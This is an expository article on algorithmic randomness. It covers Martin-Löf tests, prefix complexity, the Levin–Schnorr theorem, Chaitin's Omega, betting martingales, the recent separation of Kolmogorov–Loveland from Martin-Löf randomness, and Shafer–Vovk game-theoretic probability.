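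Martin-Löf showed that the strings rejected by any test can be compressed. A test for strings of length n rejects at most 2^(n−m) of them at level 2⁻ᵐ, and an algorithm can list the ones it rejects. A rejected string can be described by its place in the list, which takes n − m bits. (A reader who knows n can work out m from the length of the description.) So a string that fails at level 2⁻ᵐ can be shortened by m bits, apart from a constant for the algorithm that makes the list. Conversely, "reject every string that a program can shorten by more than m bits" is itself a test, by the counting argument. It is therefore a universal test for finite strings. The deficiency of a string x of length n is n − C(x|n), where C(x|n) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given n.

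Kolmogorov's idea for extending this to infinite sequences was to call a sequence random if, for some constant c, the complexity of its first n bits never falls below n − c. No sequence meets this definition. Suppose a sequence begins with 1001001101, as the quarter's string does. Putting a 1 in front gives 11001001101, which is 1,613 in binary. A program that contains only the next 1,613 bits of the sequence can print all 1,623. It counts the bits it contains, writes the count in binary and deletes the leading 1 to recover the first ten. This saves ten bits, less a constant for the instructions. The same method works on the first m bits of any sequence and saves m bits, less the constant, so every sequence has prefixes that can be shortened by as much as we like.

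The trick works because a program's length carries information in addition to its bits, and the definition of C doesn't count the bits needed to mark where the program ends. In the 1970s Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, and Chaitin independently removed this loophole by allowing only prefix-free programs, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The computer can then detect the end of a program from its bits alone, as a telephone exchange can with a dialled number. Levin already had one form of the idea in his 1971 thesis.

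The prefix complexity of x, K(x), is the length of the shortest prefix-free program for x. The invariance theorem and the proof of uncomputability apply to K as well as C. A prefix-free program that simply contains a string of n bits must also state the string's length, so K(x) can exceed n by up to about 2 log₂ n bits. In the example, a program that contains 1,613 bits must also specify that number, which uses up the ten bits it would have saved.

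Prefix-free programs also obey Kraft's inequality, on which the rest of the theory depends:

the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all strings x is at most 1.

The proof uses a computer that reads its program from coin tosses. The probability that the tosses begin with a given program of k bits is 2⁻ᵏ. They cannot begin with two different programs, because no program is the beginning of another. So the probabilities for all programs add up to at most 1, and so do those for the shortest program of each string.

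### The Levin–Schnorr theorem

With prefix complexity, Kolmogorov's idea works. An infinite sequence ω₁ω₂ω₃… passes all of Martin-Löf's tests exactly when some constant c satisfies

K(ω₁…ωₙ) ≥ n − c for every n.

Chaitin proposed this inequality as a definition of randomness, and Claus-Peter Schnorr, who refereed his paper, showed that it was equivalent to Martin-Löf's. Schnorr and Levin had each proved a similar theorem for other variants of complexity in 1973, which is why the result is named after both.

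Suppose first that no constant c works for a sequence, so for every c it has a prefix that can be compressed by more than c bits. Let U_c be the set of all sequences with a prefix x for which K(x) < |x| − c, where |x| is the length of x. An algorithm can list these prefixes by running all programs in parallel and recording each string that is more than c bits longer than the program that printed it. A fair coin produces a sequence that begins with x with probability 2^(−|x|), which is less than 2⁻ᶜ · 2^(−K(x)). By Kraft's inequality, these probabilities add up to at most 2⁻ᶜ. The sets U_c therefore form a Martin-Löf test, and the sequence fails it because it is in every U_c.

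Now suppose that a sequence fails some test. For every m it begins with a string x on the list for U₂ₘ. We can arrange the list so that no string on it is the beginning of another, and then the probabilities 2^(−|x|) add up to at most 2^(−2m). We want to give every x on this list a program of only |x| − m bits. A program of this length uses 2ᵐ · 2^(−|x|) of the total of 1 that Kraft's inequality allows, so the whole list uses at most 2ᵐ · 2^(−2m) = 2⁻ᵐ. The lists for m = 1, 2, 3, … together use at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so Kraft's inequality allows programs of these lengths for every string on every list.

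The last step is to assign the programs while the algorithm is still printing the lists. Shen compares this to a computer allocating memory. Requests arrive for blocks that take up 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of the memory, and so on. If the computer fills each request with the smallest free block that is large enough, it never runs out of space as long as the requests add up to no more than the whole memory. Assigning programs this way gives a prefix-free language in which, for every m, some prefix of the sequence can be shortened by m bits. Translating these programs into the standard language lengthens them by at most a constant, so no c satisfies the condition in the theorem.

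The theorem has a numerical version. Martin-Löf's deficiency d makes 2⁻ᵈ a p-value. Gács also uses a version in which 2ᵈ is an e-value that an algorithm can approximate from below, and he shows that converting one into the other loses only about 2 log₂ d bits. For the e-value version, the deficiency of a sequence equals, up to a constant, the largest number of bits by which a program can shorten any of its prefixes. Robert Solovay proved in 1974 that K(ω₁…ωₙ) − n tends to infinity if the sequence is random, a result that *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) includes in a list of equivalent definitions. So for every sequence, this difference either tends to infinity or keeps reaching new lows.

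### Models other than the fair coin

So far the hypothesis has always been a fair coin, but nothing in the definition of a test depends on this. Let P be any probability distribution over sequences for which an algorithm can calculate the probability P(x) that a sequence begins with x. P may describe a loaded coin, or a source with a memory. We replace the second condition for a test by the requirement that P gives Uₘ a probability of at most 2⁻ᵐ. The Levin–Schnorr theorem then says that a sequence is random relative to P if and only if, for some constant c,

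K(ω₁…ωₙ) ≥ −log₂ P(ω₁…ωₙ) − c for every n.

For the fair coin, P(ω₁…ωₙ) = 2⁻ⁿ, so −log₂ P(ω₁…ωₙ) = n. In general, −log₂ P(x) is the number of bits that an ideal code for data from P would use to encode x. Such a code gives shorter codewords to more probable strings.

Whether a sequence is random depends on the model. Eagle's record of double sixes has a 1 for each double six and a 0 for any other roll. If 1,000 rolls include 28 double sixes, then −log₂ P for the i.i.d. model with q = 1/36 is about 184, so a good code can compress the record to less than a fifth of its length. The record would be far from typical for a fair coin, but it is typical for the dice, provided no program can compress it to much less than 184 bits. In an extreme example from Vitányi, a distribution assigns probability 1 to the sequence 000…, which is then the only random sequence for that distribution.

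Gács gives a lower and an upper bound on K(x) in terms of P(x). If x is drawn from P, the probability that K(x) is more than k bits below −log₂ P(x) is less than 2⁻ᵏ. For every x, K(x) is at most −log₂ P(x) + K(P) plus a constant, where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that calculates P. If P is a simple model, the complexity of data from P is therefore almost certain to be close to −log₂ P(x).

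The second inequality also shows what is wrong with the machine built to print the quarter's string. It gives the string probability 1, so −log₂ P(x) is 0 and the inequality becomes K(x) ≤ K(P) plus a constant. The machine's description is therefore at least as long as the shortest program for the string, up to a constant. A fair comparison between the coin and a rival proposed after seeing the data must subtract the length of the rival's description from the bits the rival saves. The machine saves 20 bits, but its description takes about 20, so the net saving is about zero. The device that tosses once and repeats the result saves 19 bits on twenty zeros, and its description would be just as short if it repeated the result a thousand times.

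### A file compressor as a gambler

K itself is out of reach, but any real compressor can take its place and still give valid evidence. Consider a prefix-free code that assigns to each string x of n bits a codeword of L(x) bits. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all these strings is at most 1. If the coin is fair, each string has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected value of 2^(n−L(x)) is

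the sum over x of 2⁻ⁿ · 2^(n−L(x)) = the sum over x of 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1.

If a prefix-free code encodes an n-bit string x in L(x) bits, then 2^(n−L(x)) is an e-value against the fair coin. Each bit the code saves doubles the money of a gambler betting against the coin. *Safe Testing* (2019) derives this result for the compression program zip.

The simplest example is a code designed for one suspected string, twenty zeros. Its codeword for twenty zeros is 0, and its codeword for any other string of twenty bits is a 1 followed by the string itself. Twenty zeros then take one bit, which gives an e-value of 2¹⁹, or 524,288. Every other string takes 21 bits, which gives an e-value of 1/2. The device that repeats its first toss beat the fair coin by the same factor of 524,288, and the code serves the same purpose as that rival model.

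The general-purpose compression program gzip also provides a prefix-free code, because each gzip file marks its own end and so cannot be the beginning of another. Suppose we toss a coin 8,000 times and store the results in a 1,000-byte file, with eight tosses to a byte.

| 8,000 tosses | Size after gzip | L(x) in bits | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 29 bytes | 232 | 2^7,768 |
| Second half an exact copy of the first | about 550 bytes | about 4,400 | about 2^3,600 |
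| Ordinary results of a fair coin | 1,023 bytes | 8,184 | 2^(−184) |
| Binary digits of π | 1,023 bytes | 8,184 | 2^(−184) |

In the second row, counting the ones would show nothing unusual, but gzip replaces the copied half with a reference to the original. In ordinary tosses gzip finds no pattern it can use, so it stores the bytes unchanged and adds 23 more, and the gambler loses almost everything. The same happens with the digits of π, because gzip relies on repeated passages and on some bytes being more common than others, and it cannot detect a formula. The output of a good random number generator, which a short program can also produce, would give the same result.

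A large e-value is evidence against a fair coin, while a small one shows only that this compressor found no pattern. The shortest program that outputs x has length K(x), which exceeds the length of the gzip file by at most a constant. The e-value 2^(n−K(x)) is therefore at least as large as gzip's, up to a constant factor. The same is true for every other compressor, so up to such factors this is the best e-value of this kind, but algorithms can only approximate it from below.

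We should compare L(x) with the number of tosses, not the size of the file. A text file uses a whole byte for each 0 or 1, so gzip will reduce it to a small fraction of its size whatever the tosses are. We must also choose the code before seeing the data, like any other bet. If we do, saving seven bits is enough to reject the fair coin at the 1% level, because a fair coin allows a saving that large with probability at most 1/2⁷, or 1/128. *Using Information Theory Approach to Randomness Testing* constructs such tests from arbitrary lossless compressors and proves that their error rate never exceeds the chosen level. According to *Calibrating random number generator tests* (2021), tests based on real compressors such as zip are quite effective.

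Gács uses an example of Levin's to show how complexity overcomes the apparent handicap of having to choose a bet in advance. A country's ruling party wins 30 elections in a row, each with between 99 and 100 per cent of the vote. At every second election, the first digit after the decimal point is the corresponding digit of π. A bet on exactly this pattern would have multiplied the stake by 10¹⁵, but nobody would have thought of placing it beforehand. The bet that pays according to complexity, with a payoff of 2^(n−K(x)) for coin tosses, is the same whatever the pattern, so it needs no such foresight. It also multiplies the stake by 10¹⁵, apart from a constant factor for describing π and the rule about every second election.

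### A random number with a definition

It is tempting to think that nobody could ever specify a Martin-Löf random sequence, since an algorithm that printed it would make it non-random. But there are definitions that do not provide an algorithm. Chaitin's example is the number

Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all prefix-free programs p that eventually stop.

Ω is the probability that a computer stops if it reads its program from coin tosses. It is at most 1, by the argument for Kraft's inequality. Its value depends on the programming language, but once we fix the language, Ω is a definite number with a definite sequence of binary digits.

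That sequence is Martin-Löf random. Suppose we know the first n bits of Ω, and let Ωₙ be the number they form. We run all programs in parallel and keep a running total, adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p stops, until the total reaches Ωₙ. After that, no other program of n bits or fewer can ever stop, because it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Ω, which is less than Ωₙ + 2⁻ⁿ. So we have found every program of up to n bits that stops, and the first string that none of them prints has a complexity greater than n. We obtained that string from the first n bits of Ω by a fixed procedure, which takes some number c of bits to write down. Those n bits therefore have a complexity of at least n − c, and by the Levin–Schnorr theorem Ω is random.

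Bienvenu and Shen point out that Levin and Alexander Zvonkin described a specific random number before Ω, in 1970. It is the smallest number outside a certain set that covers all the non-random ones. Bienvenu and Shen think Ω became famous because its definition has a simple meaning. That definition involves no more chance than the definition of π does, so the bits of Ω are a clear case of outcome randomness without process randomness. They have every property that an algorithm could test for in the tosses of a fair coin.

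An algorithm can approximate Ω from below by waiting for programs to stop, but it cannot determine how many digits are already final. Vitányi explains how those digits could be used to answer mathematical questions. A program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one, is well under 10,000 bits long. The first 10,000 bits of Ω would therefore be enough to decide whether such a number exists, along with any other question that a search program of up to 10,000 bits could settle by stopping. Extracting the answers would be infeasible in practice, because the time needed to find all the programs of up to n bits that stop, even given the first n bits of Ω, grows faster than any computable function of n.

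## What if no gambler can beat the sequence?

Defining randomness by betting is older than defining it by tests or compression. Ville proposed it in the same 1939 book as his counterexample to collectives. Bienvenu and Shen explain what was new in it by comparing two sets of casino rules. Under von Mises's rules, the gambler chooses which tosses to bet on, but every bet is one dollar. She can go into unlimited debt, and she wins only if her profit per toss does not shrink to zero, so a profit that grows like the square root of the number of tosses does not count. Under Ville's rules, she starts with one dollar and cannot borrow. She can stake any or all of her capital on each toss, and she wins if it grows beyond every bound.

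In a review of one of Ville's first papers, the probabilist William Feller wrote that Ville wanted to change von Mises's concept "aus unerfindlichen Gründen" (for unfathomable reasons).

### Martingales and Ville's inequality

A martingale on binary strings is a function m that gives every finite string x a number m(x) ≥ 0, the gambler's capital after the coin has produced x. She bets at even odds, so what she would gain from one result of the next toss equals what she would lose from the other. Her present capital is therefore the average of the two amounts she may have after the toss:

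m(x) = [m(x0) + m(x1)] / 2,

where x0 and x1 are x with a 0 or a 1 added at the end. Any nonnegative function that satisfies this fairness equation describes a way of betting, because the stake on a one after x is m(x1) − m(x). (If this is negative, she bets on a zero.)

By Ville's inequality, if such a gambler starts with one dollar and the coin is fair, the probability that she ever has C dollars or more is at most 1/C. To prove it, suppose that she plays for at most N tosses and stops betting as soon as she has at least C dollars. Her capital still satisfies the fairness equation after she stops, and applying the equation N times shows that her starting capital of 1 is the average of her final capital over all 2ᴺ strings of length N. Let f be the fraction of these strings on which she reaches C. They contribute at least f · C to the average, and the other strings cannot contribute less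 than zero, so f is at most 1/C. This bound does not depend on N, so it also holds for a game that never ends.

Conversely, for any set containing a fraction ε of the strings of length N, some gambler multiplies her money by 1/ε on every string in the set. If she starts with one dollar, her capital after x is the share of the strings beginning with x that belong to the set, divided by ε. For example, three tosses all come out the same with probability 1/4. To turn one dollar into four whenever this happens, the gambler bets nothing on the first toss, everything on the second matching the first, and everything on the third matching the second. So a test that wrongly rejects a fair coin with probability ε is equivalent to a bet that pays 1/ε when the test rejects.

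### Sixty heads in a hundred tosses

Suppose that a gambler stakes 20% of her capital on heads at every toss. Heads multiplies her capital by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, in whatever order they came, she has

1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

dollars for each dollar she started with. By Ville's inequality, a fair coin would let her reach this amount with probability at most 1/7.5, or 0.13. This is mild evidence against the coin. The p-value for 60 or more heads in a planned 100 tosses is smaller, 0.028. If heads keep coming at the same rate, her capital grows by about 2% per toss, and after 1,000 tosses with 600 heads she has about 556 million dollars.

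The factors 1.2 and 0.8 are 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5, so her capital is the probability of the tosses for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, divided by their probability for a fair coin. Every martingale is a ratio of this kind, with the probability under some rival source in the numerator, and choosing how to bet amounts to choosing the rival. Because our gambler has chosen a coin with a strong bias, she loses money if 100 tosses contain 55 heads or fewer. A coin that lands heads 52% of the time will therefore ruin her, even though it is not fair.

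She can protect herself by dividing her money among several strategies. A weighted average of martingales is also a martingale, and if one of them grows without bound, so does the average. For example, if she puts 50 cents into the strategy above and 50 cents into one that stakes 20% on tails instead, she ends with about $3.75 whether the 100 tosses contain 60 heads or 60 tails.

The average may even include infinitely many strategies. A gambler can use such an average to beat the sequences in Ville's counterexample, where the ones never fall behind the zeros. If the lead of the ones tends to infinity, she can bet one dollar on a one every time. She never goes broke, and her profit equals the lead. Otherwise there is a number d such that, from some position T onwards, the lead never drops below d but keeps returning to it. Whenever the lead equals d, the next term must be a one, so she can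 safely stake everything. She doesn't know d and T, so she sets aside a little money for each possible pair.

### Schnorr's objection

Schnorr connected martingales with Martin-Löf's tests in a book based on his 1970 lectures. He had not read Ville and had learned of martingales indirectly. He proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if no martingale that an algorithm can approximate from below grows without bound along it.

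Suppose first that such a martingale, starting from one dollar, grows without bound on a sequence. Let Uₖ be the set of all sequences on which its capital ever exceeds 2ᵏ. An algorithm can list the strings at which this happens, because the approximation to the capital eventually passes 2ᵏ. By Ville's inequality, Uₖ has probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. These sets form a Martin-Löf test, and the sequence fails it.

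Conversely, suppose that a sequence fails a test U₁, U₂, U₃, …. Let mₖ(x) be the probability that fair coin flips produce a sequence in Uₖ, given that they begin with x. Each mₖ is a martingale. It starts at 2⁻ᵏ or less and reaches 1 once x begins with a string on the list for Uₖ. The sum m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + … therefore starts at 1 or less and grows without bound along the sequence. An algorithm can approximate the sum from below, since the lists that define the sets only get longer.

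Schnorr was not happy with his own theorem. To place a bet, a gambler must know her stake, m(x1) − m(x). Here the algorithm gives her only estimates of m that may still rise, so she cannot be sure how much to bet, or even on which side. In general, no algorithm can compute even her starting capital. Schnorr also saw no reason to allow approximations from below but not from above. He concluded that Martin-Löf's definition excludes too many sequences, and called the ones that satisfy it *hyperzufällig*, "hyperrandom".

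Schnorr proposed two weaker notions. A sequence is computably random if no martingale that an algorithm can compute wins against it. It is Schnorr random if no computable martingale wins at a rate that somebody could notice, meaning that the gambler's capital after n tosses does not exceed h(n) infinitely often for any computable function h that grows without bound. In terms of tests, Schnorr randomness requires Uₖ to have a probability of exactly 2⁻ᵏ, so an observer always knows how much probability the rest of the list will add. Both notions are strong enough to imply the law of large numbers, because some computable martingale grows exponentially on any sequence that violates it, like the 2% per toss above.

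If we allow only computable betting strategies, no single one is enough to define randomness. Given any computable martingale, we can build a sequence by choosing at each position a bit on which the gambler does not gain. She never makes a profit on this sequence, yet an algorithm can generate it, and a gambler who knows the algorithm can double her money at every toss. So there is no universal computable martingale to match Martin-Löf's universal test.

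The same trick shows that some computably random sequences are not Martin-Löf random. We number all programs that might compute a martingale, add the genuine martingales in one weighted sum, and always write the bit on which the sum does not grow. If we give each added martingale a small enough weight, the sum stays below two dollars, so no martingale in it can grow without bound. An algorithm could do all this except decide which programs compute martingales, which takes one yes-or-no answer per program. We can bring in the second program after a thousand positions, the third after a million, and so on. The first million bits then depend on only two answers, so a short program can print them. By the Levin–Schnorr theorem, such a sequence is far from Martin-Löf random.

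Martin-Löf's definition also handles independence better. Van Lambalgen proved in 1990 that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when its odd-numbered terms are Martin-Löf random and its even-numbered terms are Martin-Löf random even for algorithms that can look up the odd-numbered ones. Computable randomness lacks this property. In *Kolmogorov-Loveland Randomness and Stochasticity*, Merkle, Miller and colleagues give a computably random sequence in which a gambler who can look up one half of the terms can win unlimited money betting on the other half.

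### Letting the gambler choose the bit

Letting the gambler read the sequence in any order strengthens computable randomness while keeping her strategies playable. Kolmogorov, with his face-down cards, and Donald Loveland had already allowed this for selection rules. In 1998 Muchnik, Semenov and Vladimir Uspensky applied the idea to betting. The gambler picks any position she has not yet looked at, stakes part of her capital on the bit there, and then sees it. She may also look at a bit without betting on it. An algorithm computes each position and stake from the bits she has seen so far. A sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random if no such strategy makes her capital grow without bound.

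Ville's inequality still holds in this game because, with a fair coin, each unread bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever order she reads the bits in. So every Martin-Löf random sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random.

Choosing the order in which she reads the bits helps the gambler only if she never reads some of them. Merkle and colleagues point out that a strategy that eventually reads every position of every sequence can be replaced by an ordinary one that reads from left to right. Miller and Nies note in *Randomness and Computability* that an algorithm can list the positions the gambler reads, but in general can't tell whether she will ever read a given one, so some people may doubt that the game should count as computable.

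Gamblers in this game also can't pool their money as ordinary gamblers can. Two of them may want the same bits in different orders, and once one has looked at a bit, the other can't bet on it. Merkle and colleagues show that no single strategy wins on every sequence for which some algorithm can list the positions of the ones, but that two strategies can be chosen so that at least one wins on each such sequence.

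The table lists the notions from the strongest to the weakest.

| Notion of randomness | Gamblers who must fail |
|---|---|
| Martin-Löf | Those who bet on the next bit and whose capital an algorithm can approximate from below |
| Kolmogorov–Loveland | Those who compute their stakes and choose which unread bit to bet on |
| Partial computable | Those who compute their stakes on the next bit, with a program that may run forever on strings that do not begin the sequence |
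| Computable | Those who compute their stakes on the next bit, with a program that always answers |
| Schnorr | Those who compute their stakes on the next bit and win at a noticeable rate |

Each notion implies the ones below it, and none of the implications can be reversed. Computable randomness implies that a sequence is a collective in Church's sense, because a gambler can make money from any biased subsequence that a computable selection rule picks out. Ville's counterexample shows that the converse is false. By 2006, mathematicians had settled all of these relations except whether Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness is the same as Martin-Löf randomness, which remained one of the leading open problems in the field until November 2026.

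### How close the two notions are

*Kolmogorov-Loveland Randomness and Stochasticity* and *Computable randomness and betting for computable probability spaces* (2012) both report that most researchers believed Martin-Löf randomness and Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness were different. But for years the results showed how similar they were. If a sequence is not Martin-Löf random, then for every c it has a beginning that a program can shorten by c bits. Muchnik proved that if an algorithm can also compute the length of such a beginning from c, then the sequence is not Kolmogorov–Loveland random either. So if a sequence were Kolmogorov–Loveland random but not Martin-Löf random, it would have these compressible beginnings, but no algorithm could compute their lengths from c.

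In 2006 Merkle and colleagues proved that if we split a Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence into its odd-numbered and even-numbered terms, at least one half is Martin-Löf random. (The same is true of any other split that an algorithm can compute.) Suppose that neither half were. Each would then fail the universal test, so at every level m, the algorithm that prints the test's strings would eventually print a string that begins that half. At infinitely many levels, the string for one of the halves, say the odd one, is printed no earlier than the string for the other. The gambler reads the odd half without betting until its string for level m is printed. If the even half's string was printed no later, the even half begins with one of the strings printed so far. These strings are finite in number and have a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵐ, so she can bet on them and multiply her stake by at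 least 2ᵐ. If the even half's string is the later one at infinitely many levels instead, a second gambler wins by exchanging the two roles.

By splitting repeatedly, they found that for any share of positions below 100%, such as 99%, a Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence is Martin-Löf random on some computable set containing that share. But a sequence can be random on all such sets without being random as a whole. They built an example by dividing the positions into finite intervals and making the last bit of each interval show whether the number of ones before it in the interval is odd or even. Any computable selection of positions that leaves out infinitely many misses at least one bit of almost every interval. Without that bit, the odd-even rule gives no information about the other bits, so the selected terms are random. A gambler who reads the whole sequence from left to right can still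 win, because an algorithm can give her a few candidates for the end of each interval.

Other kinds of gamblers were already known to beat every sequence that is not Martin-Löf random. In each case, the proof had produced a finite team of strategies with the following property. For any amount of money, there is a probability so small that, if an algorithm can list a set of sequences with at most this probability, at least one member of the team earns the amount on each sequence in the set. In *Kolmogorov-Loveland betting strategies lose the Betting game on open sets*, Tomislav Petrović (2024) proved that no finite team of Kolmogorov–Loveland gamblers has this property. If each gambler has a fixed limit on her capital, there are such sets of arbitrarily small probability that contain a sequence on which all the gamblers stay under their limits. This did not settle the problem, because the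 sequence could change with the set, whereas a sequence that fails a test must lie in all of the test's sets. *Betting strategies with bounded splits* (2022) had already ruled out some pairs of gamblers, according to how many of the first positions they bet on.

The latest partial result again suggests that Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness is close to Martin-Löf randomness. *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?* (Petrović, 2026) showed that certain fixed reading rules extract a Martin-Löf random sequence from every Kolmogorov–Loveland random one. One such rule starts at position 1 and moves from position k to 2k if the bit there is 0, and to 2k + 1 if it is 1. It always moves to the right, and only one history of bits leads to each position. Petrović also proved that no algorithm defined on all infinite sequences turns every partial computably random sequence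 into a Martin-Löf random one.

### Hidden parity equations

In November 2026, Liu and Meng proved in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness* that Martin-Löf randomness is strictly stronger than Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness. They used OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra to help with the construction and proof.

For example, three fair bits at positions a, b and c might always have an even sum, so that only 000, 011, 101 and 110 are possible. Any two of the bits are independent, but together they determine the third. A gambler who knows the positions can therefore look at two bits without betting, then double her money on the third. If she doesn't know the positions, the bits look like ordinary tosses, and by the time she has read all three and could notice that their sum is even, it is too late to bet on them. A test, however, can check the sum after all three bits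 are known.

A parity equation fixes whether the sum of certain bits is even or odd. A single equation that holds is not evidence against a fair coin, because there are 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, and in ordinary coin tosses about half of these triples have an even sum. Liu and Meng therefore use systems of equations. A fair coin satisfies r independent equations with probability 2⁻ʳ. Programs of d bits can describe at most 2ᵈ such systems, so if d is much smaller than r, a fair coin is very unlikely to satisfy any of them.

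This gives a Martin-Löf test. To build Uₘ, an algorithm runs all programs in parallel. Whenever a program of d bits prints a system of at least 2d + m + 1 independent equations, the algorithm adds all sequences that satisfy the system. The sequences added for programs of d bits have total probability at most 2ᵈ · 2^(−2d−m−1) = 2^(−d−m−1). Summing over d = 0, 1, 2, … shows that Uₘ has probability at most 2⁻ᵐ.

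Liu and Meng then choose infinitely many separate blocks of positions, each with its own system of equations. The bits in each block are a random solution of its system, and all the other bits are fair tosses. Every block has a description short enough for the test, so every sequence produced this way fails it. The hard part is proving that, with probability 1, no Kolmogorov–Loveland gambler can beat the sequence.

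For a system of r equations, the block has r² positions, hidden in a pool of r⁸. Liu and Meng choose the block and its equations from a list of r²⁴ candidates. If r is 1,000, the block has a million positions in a pool of 10²⁴, and it takes only about 240 bits to specify the chosen candidate. The length of the rest of the description, which includes the programs of the gamblers to be defeated, hardly depends on r, so a large enough r outweighs it.

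If a gambler leaves 1% of the pool unread, about 10,000 positions of the block normally remain unread, far more than the number of equations. For most candidates, the equations then determine none of the bits she reads, so she is betting on fair tosses.

If instead she reads the whole pool, the equations must determine some of the bits before she gets to them. To win, she would have to bet on those bits, but each position occurs in at most two out of every 10¹⁸ candidate blocks. Liu and Meng show that any strategy can be made more cautious and still win on every sequence where it won before. In the cautious version, the squares of the fractions of her capital that she stakes add up to at most 1/2. Over a pool of 10²⁴ positions, the fractions themselves then add up to at most about 7 × 10¹¹. Over an average candidate block, they add up to at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, so there are blocks on which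 she stakes almost nothing.

They choose the first block to work against the first gambler on a list of all computable strategies, the second against the first two gamblers, and so on. They also choose whether the sums are even or odd so that these gamblers profit as little as possible. For any given gambler, all but finitely many blocks are therefore chosen to work against her. On those blocks, the fractions of her capital that she stakes on predetermined bits have a finite sum, with probability 1. Even if she wins all of those bets, they multiply her capital by a finite factor. On the remaining bits she is playing a fair game, in which her capital cannot grow without bound if she uses the cautious version of her strategy.

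### Do tests, compression and betting agree?

Tests and compression define the same random sequences, by the Levin–Schnorr theorem. Betting also defines them if gamblers may have capital that an algorithm can only approximate from below, but Schnorr objected that nobody could play like that. Merkle and colleagues wrote that a proof that Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness coincides with Martin-Löf randomness would be a striking argument against his criticism, because gamblers who always know their stakes would then be just as powerful. Liu and Meng have proved that the two notions differ.

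Another answer to Schnorr's criticism depends on what gamblers may bet on. Petrović describes gamblers who may bet on any statement about finitely many bits, such as "the sum of these three bits is even", and who learn only whether the statement is true. Such a gambler knows all her stakes, and a single computable strategy of this kind wins on every sequence that is not Martin-Löf random.

Suppose, for example, that an algorithm is printing the strings for level 10 of a test, which have a total probability of at most 1/1,024. We can assume that none of them is the beginning of another. Each time a string appears, the gambler bets that the sequence begins with it, and her stake in dollars is 1,024 times the string's probability. Her stakes total at most one dollar, and if one bet succeeds, she has at least $1,023. She can then do the same at a higher level.

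A Kolmogorov–Loveland gambler could place any one of these bets one bit of the string at a time. But once she has seen those bits, she can't bet on them again, and the algorithm may later print other strings that require bets on them.

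## Can probability be built from betting alone?

The gamblers described so far all bet at odds that everyone knew before the game began. Shafer and Vovk dropped this restriction. In their theory, someone quotes a price before each outcome, and the price may change from round to round for any reason. A bettor buys or sells at that price, and Shafer and Vovk define probabilities by how much money he can be sure of making. They published the theory in *Probability and Finance* in 2001 and a mature version in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (Shafer and Vovk, 2019).

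The idea of building probability from betting goes back to 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed how to divide the prize of a contest that ends early. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (Frongillo, 2025) illustrates their two methods with a best-of-three match for $100 that breaks off after Alexa has lost the first game to Calen. Fermat counted the four ways the two remaining games could go. Alexa wins the prize in one of them, so she deserves $25. Pascal worked backwards from what Alexa's position would be worth after the next game. If she won, the players would be level and her position would be worth $50. If she lost, it would be worth nothing. Her current position is worth the average, $25.

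Pascal's method also gives a way to bet. Someone with $25 can bet it on Alexa at even odds and, if she wins, bet the resulting $50 on her again. He ends with $100 if she wins the prize and with nothing otherwise. He needs even odds on each game when it is played, but no probability distribution over the whole match.

### The forecasting game

In Shafer and Vovk's basic game, each round concerns one event, such as rain tomorrow, and has four steps.

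1. Forecaster announces pₙ, a number between 0 and 1. This is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.
2. Skeptic buys sₙ tickets. The number need not be whole, and if it is negative, he sells.
3. Reality announces the outcome yₙ, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.
4. Skeptic's capital becomes Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

Skeptic starts with $1 and may never place a bet that could put him in debt. If Forecaster announces a 0.3 chance of rain and Skeptic buys half a ticket, he gains 35 cents if it rains and loses 15 cents if it doesn't. Every player sees all earlier moves, so Reality may take Skeptic's bet into account. But "Reality" is a name for whatever settles the outcomes and need not have a strategy.

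The upper probability of an event is the smallest starting capital with which Skeptic can be certain of staying out of debt and of having at least $1 if the event happens. Strictly, he may need a tiny amount more. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability that the event does not happen. For three tosses at even odds, the upper probability that all come out the same is 1/4, because Skeptic can turn 25 cents into a dollar whenever this happens. He needs 75 cents to have a dollar whenever they do not all come out the same, so the lower probability that they all do is also 1/4.

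Upper and lower probabilities can differ when Skeptic cannot bet on everything. They agree in an example from the introduction to Shafer and Vovk (2001), in which a share costs $8 today and will cost either $5 or $10 tomorrow. Skeptic has 60 cents and bets on a fifth of a share. He gains 40 cents if the price rises and loses 60 cents if it falls, so he ends with either a dollar or nothing. The upper and lower probabilities of a rise are both 0.6.

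Now suppose that the price may also stay at $8. The upper probability of a rise is still 0.6, but the lower probability falls to 0, because a bettor who wants to have a dollar whenever the share doesn't rise must start with a dollar. No trade in the share earns him anything if its price doesn't move. Today's price therefore only limits the probability of a rise to between 0 and 0.6.

### A law of large numbers without a distribution

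Let dₙ = yₙ − pₙ be the error of the nth forecast. Shafer and Vovk (2001) prove in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers* that Skeptic, the bettor, has a strategy that never risks debt and makes him infinitely rich unless the average error (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n tends to 0.

To construct it, fix a fraction ε of at most 1/2 and let Skeptic always buy εK tickets, where K is his current capital. Each round then multiplies his capital by 1 + εdₙ. Because dₙ is never below −1, he loses at most the fraction ε of his money in a round. After n rounds he has

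Kₙ = (1 + εd₁)(1 + εd₂) · … · (1 + εdₙ).

Since ln(1 + t) is at least t − t² whenever t ≥ −1/2, and no dᵢ² exceeds 1,

ln Kₙ ≥ ε(d₁ + … + dₙ) − ε²n.

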